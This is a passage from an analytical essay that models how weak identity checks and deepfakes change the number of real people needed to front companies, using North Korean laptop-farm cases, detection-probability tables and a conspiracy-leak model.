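| Chapman's home, October 2023 | 1 | More than 90 laptops | More than 90 |
| Wang investigation, October 2024 | 8 | More than 70 laptops and remote-access devices | About 9 |
| 14 states, June 2025 | 21 | About 137 laptops | About 6.5 |
| Texas, September 2026 | More than 40 | About 187 laptops and remote-access devices | Under 5 |

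The devices that agents seized in Texas were spread across more than 40 homes, though two or three homes like Chapman's could have held them all. The averages may have fallen partly because of which places the FBI chose to search, and some of those were only suspected laptop farms. The head of the FBI's cyber division said that one facilitator often hosts dozens or even hundreds of laptops (Volz, *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream*).

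The FBI also says the workers are turning to paid helpers to get around improved detection and to hold more jobs at once. Americans now appear on camera, attend interviews and submit fingerprints for them. This is the clearest official support so far for the argument that stronger checks lead criminals to recruit real people, although the FBI gives no figures comparing the periods before and after the checks improved.

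The workers also rely more on AI to create résumés, photographs and videos, according to Volz. The number of human helpers has grown as the fakes have improved. AI may have reduced the human work that each job requires while the workers took on more jobs, or the fakes may help only with the early stages of an application. The published cases don't show which explanation is right.

### When can a false identity replace a person?

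A false identity never satisfies a rule that requires a natural person. If the map seller named an invented control person, the role would still be legally empty, and whoever certified the form would have made a false statement. Weak identity checks therefore don't change how many people the law requires, though they can let a business operate with fewer.

A false identity can replace a willing human only where nobody has to appear in person. It may be enough for the US tax form, for a bank that accepts a photocopied driving licence, or for a face check that uses weak software, but not for a German land sale or a court that requires a witness to testify in person.

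A company still needs its named people after it passes the first check. A bank may review the account, a tax office may write to the responsible party, or a supplier may ask to speak to the director. North Korean workers appear to lose accounts regularly to later checks. The FBI reports that they change bank accounts and addresses unusually often because of bans and other disruptions, and earlier FBI guidance tells employers to watch for staff whose banks keep closing their accounts.

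Suppose an owner uses 10 false identities, each identity faces 4 checks, and each check has an independent 5% chance of catching a false identity. The chance that a given identity passes all 4 checks is 0.95⁴, or about 81%. The 10 identities face 40 checks in total, so the chance that none is caught is 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

The 5% figure is an assumption and describes a very weak check. The better products in the US government's tests stopped nearly all the fakes that testers showed them, though a later check such as a letter or a phone call might well catch fewer. The result changes a great deal with the detection rate:

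| Chance of detection at each check | One identity passes 4 checks | All 10 identities pass 40 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 67% |
| 5% | 81% | 13% |
| 20% | 41% | 0.01% |

Similarly, even weak checks can expose a large group of false identities if they are repeated often enough. If the ten identities faced the same four checks every year, and each check had a 5% chance of catching each identity, the chance that all ten lasted three years would be about 0.2%.

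The 13% is the chance that the checks catch none of the ten identities, but an owner may be able to tolerate some losses. On average, the checks would catch about two of the ten. If each of the ten was the named person for ten companies, about 19 companies would lose their named person and the other 81 would carry on. Whether the owner could accept this depends on whether the first discovery leads investigators to the other identities.

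### How linked accounts change the odds

The calculation assumes that the checks are independent. Checks on accounts that one owner controls are unlikely to be, so the calculated figure could be too high or too low.

The owner is more likely to avoid detection if the checks share weaknesses. If the same tool produced all ten identities and every bank uses the same detection software, software that misses one identity will probably miss the others. In the extreme case, all ten identities pass or fail each check together, so there are effectively only four separate checks. The chance that none is caught is then 81% instead of 13%.

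Traces that the accounts share help the investigator. Ten companies with the same owner may use the same address, device, website design or payment route. Each pair of identities then gives investigators another opportunity to notice something. Ten identities form 45 pairs, and if each pair had an independent 1% chance of revealing a match, the chance of no match would be 64%. Twenty identities form 190 pairs, and the chance falls to 15%. Doubling the number of identities more than quadruples the number of pairs. (The matches wouldn't really be independent either, since an address that links two companies may link all ten.)

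These links also make each discovery more serious. If the ten identities had nothing in common, a bank that caught one would close the accounts of that identity's ten companies. If all ten shared an address, the bank or the police could find all 100 companies.

Investigators use such links. Naked Capitalism's *At least half of the 21,500 companies revealed by the Guardian/ICIJ* (2012) started from New Zealand's public register, looked at which agents the nominees had worked with, and traced just under 11,000 of the 21,500 companies to 16 nominees with close ties to one agent. ITPro's *FBI issues guidance for enterprises* reports that the FBI advises employers to check whether job applicants share résumé content or contact details with other applicants.

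Many honest companies share addresses and software with others, so a match on either proves little by itself. The FBI recommends combining many weak signals and warns that aggressive controls could harm legitimate workers. The same caution seems right for companies. A match is still a good reason to ask who owns the company, because an honest owner can answer.

### Will a human collaborator talk?

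An owner who hires willing people to hide behind takes a different risk, because any of them may reveal the arrangement. An honest owner doesn't face this risk. For example, if the map seller's founder is its real control person, there is no hidden arrangement to reveal.

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, offers a model of this risk. He assumes that each person who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, whether on purpose or by accident. With N people, the chance that the secret comes out within t years is

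L = 1 − e^(−tφ), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that insiders eventually exposed: the US government's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, and faulty forensic work at the FBI. His estimates range from about 4 to 245 in a million per person per year. Even at the highest rate, ten people would have only a 1% chance of exposing a secret within four years.

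Grimes's figures are a poor guide to paid fronts, although they make human collaborators look far safer for a dishonest owner than false identities. He deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators. For PRISM, he counted all 30,000 employees of the National Security Agency as people who could have exposed it, though far fewer would have known about it, which makes each person look more discreet than they were. The insiders also had careers at large institutions, which gave them much more reason to stay loyal than a front who earned a few thousand dollars.

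A rough estimate from the Wang case is very different. Six people in the US took part in the scheme, which lasted almost four years. Grimes assumes that a secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. On that assumption, each of the six had about a 3% chance per year of exposing the scheme. Ten such people would have about a 30% chance of going four years without exposing it. If the rate were 5%, their chance would be 13%, the same as for ten false identities checked once a year.

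The 3% is only an illustration, because it comes from one case, which is known because it failed. It also counts exposure by any route, including police work, while Grimes models only leaks from inside. Other schemes lasted for very different periods. Matthew Knoot ran a laptop farm for about 13 months before the FBI searched his home, and Erick Prince supplied workers through his own company for about four years, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

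The model also assumes that the risk stays constant over time. Grimes's later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* calls the process "memoryless", meaning that someone who has kept quiet for five years is as likely to talk tomorrow as someone who joined yesterday. But Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told Volz that helpers get hooked on easy money, then face further requests and feel they are in too deep to stop. By then they may be less willing to talk, for fear of incriminating themselves, or more willing, because they want a deal with prosecutors.

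A bank that discovers a false identity may learn little about the owner, whereas a collaborator may be able to say who paid them. But many nominees know almost nothing about the business, which protects the owner.

### Do weaker checks reduce the number by much?

The next table counts the living people an owner needs to fill the human roles. It counts the owner only if they fill one of those roles. The last two columns assume that false identities pass every remote check, which gives the lowest possible numbers.

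| Situation | Sound checks | Weak checks, nobody has to appear | Weak checks, somebody has to appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 company | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 companies, no limit per person | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 companies, limit of 20 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 companies, suspicion above 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

On these figures, weaker identity checks can save an owner at most one person if there is no limit on how many companies one person can serve. That supports the view that deepfakes affect the number of people needed less than the rules do, because one willing person can already serve 100 companies in Delaware or the UK. Willing people are also cheap and fairly easy to find. Nominees charged as little as $90, and CrowdStrike identified an average of two new laptop farms a day in September 2026. An owner who can hire a real person for that price has little reason to risk a false identity that may fail a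 later check.

The difference between having one person and having none is larger than it looks, because the police can interview even someone who is only a paid front. If the company's only named person doesn't exist, they have to start by investigating its payments and servers.

Weaker checks also help owners who would otherwise need several people to avoid suspicion. An owner who replaces ten collaborators with one collaborator and some false identities has nine fewer people who might talk. The false identities could fail checks, but an owner who can easily make new ones may prefer that risk, because an invented person can't inform the police.

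There is little evidence for a business with no real people in its human roles. FinCEN's deepfake alert doesn't show how many of the false accounts belonged to companies. North Koreans allegedly laundered stolen cryptocurrency through exchange accounts opened with fraudulent Malaysian identity documents, according to the Justice Department's description of a 2025 indictment. Such accounts can help move money quickly, but a business that trades for years has to pass many more checks to keep its account open.

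An ordinary owner of one company will probably remain the one person behind it, because using their own name is easier and safer than inventing someone. A hidden owner of a purely digital business could possibly operate with no named person for a while, but that seems hard to sustain. The first serious dispute may require a witness or director to appear, and the owner would then have to produce a real person or abandon the company.

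Weak identity checks do the most damage to rules that limit how many companies a person may serve. A hundred Indian private companies need ten directors, but if the registrar can't verify that ten names belong to ten people, one person could fill all ten positions under different names.
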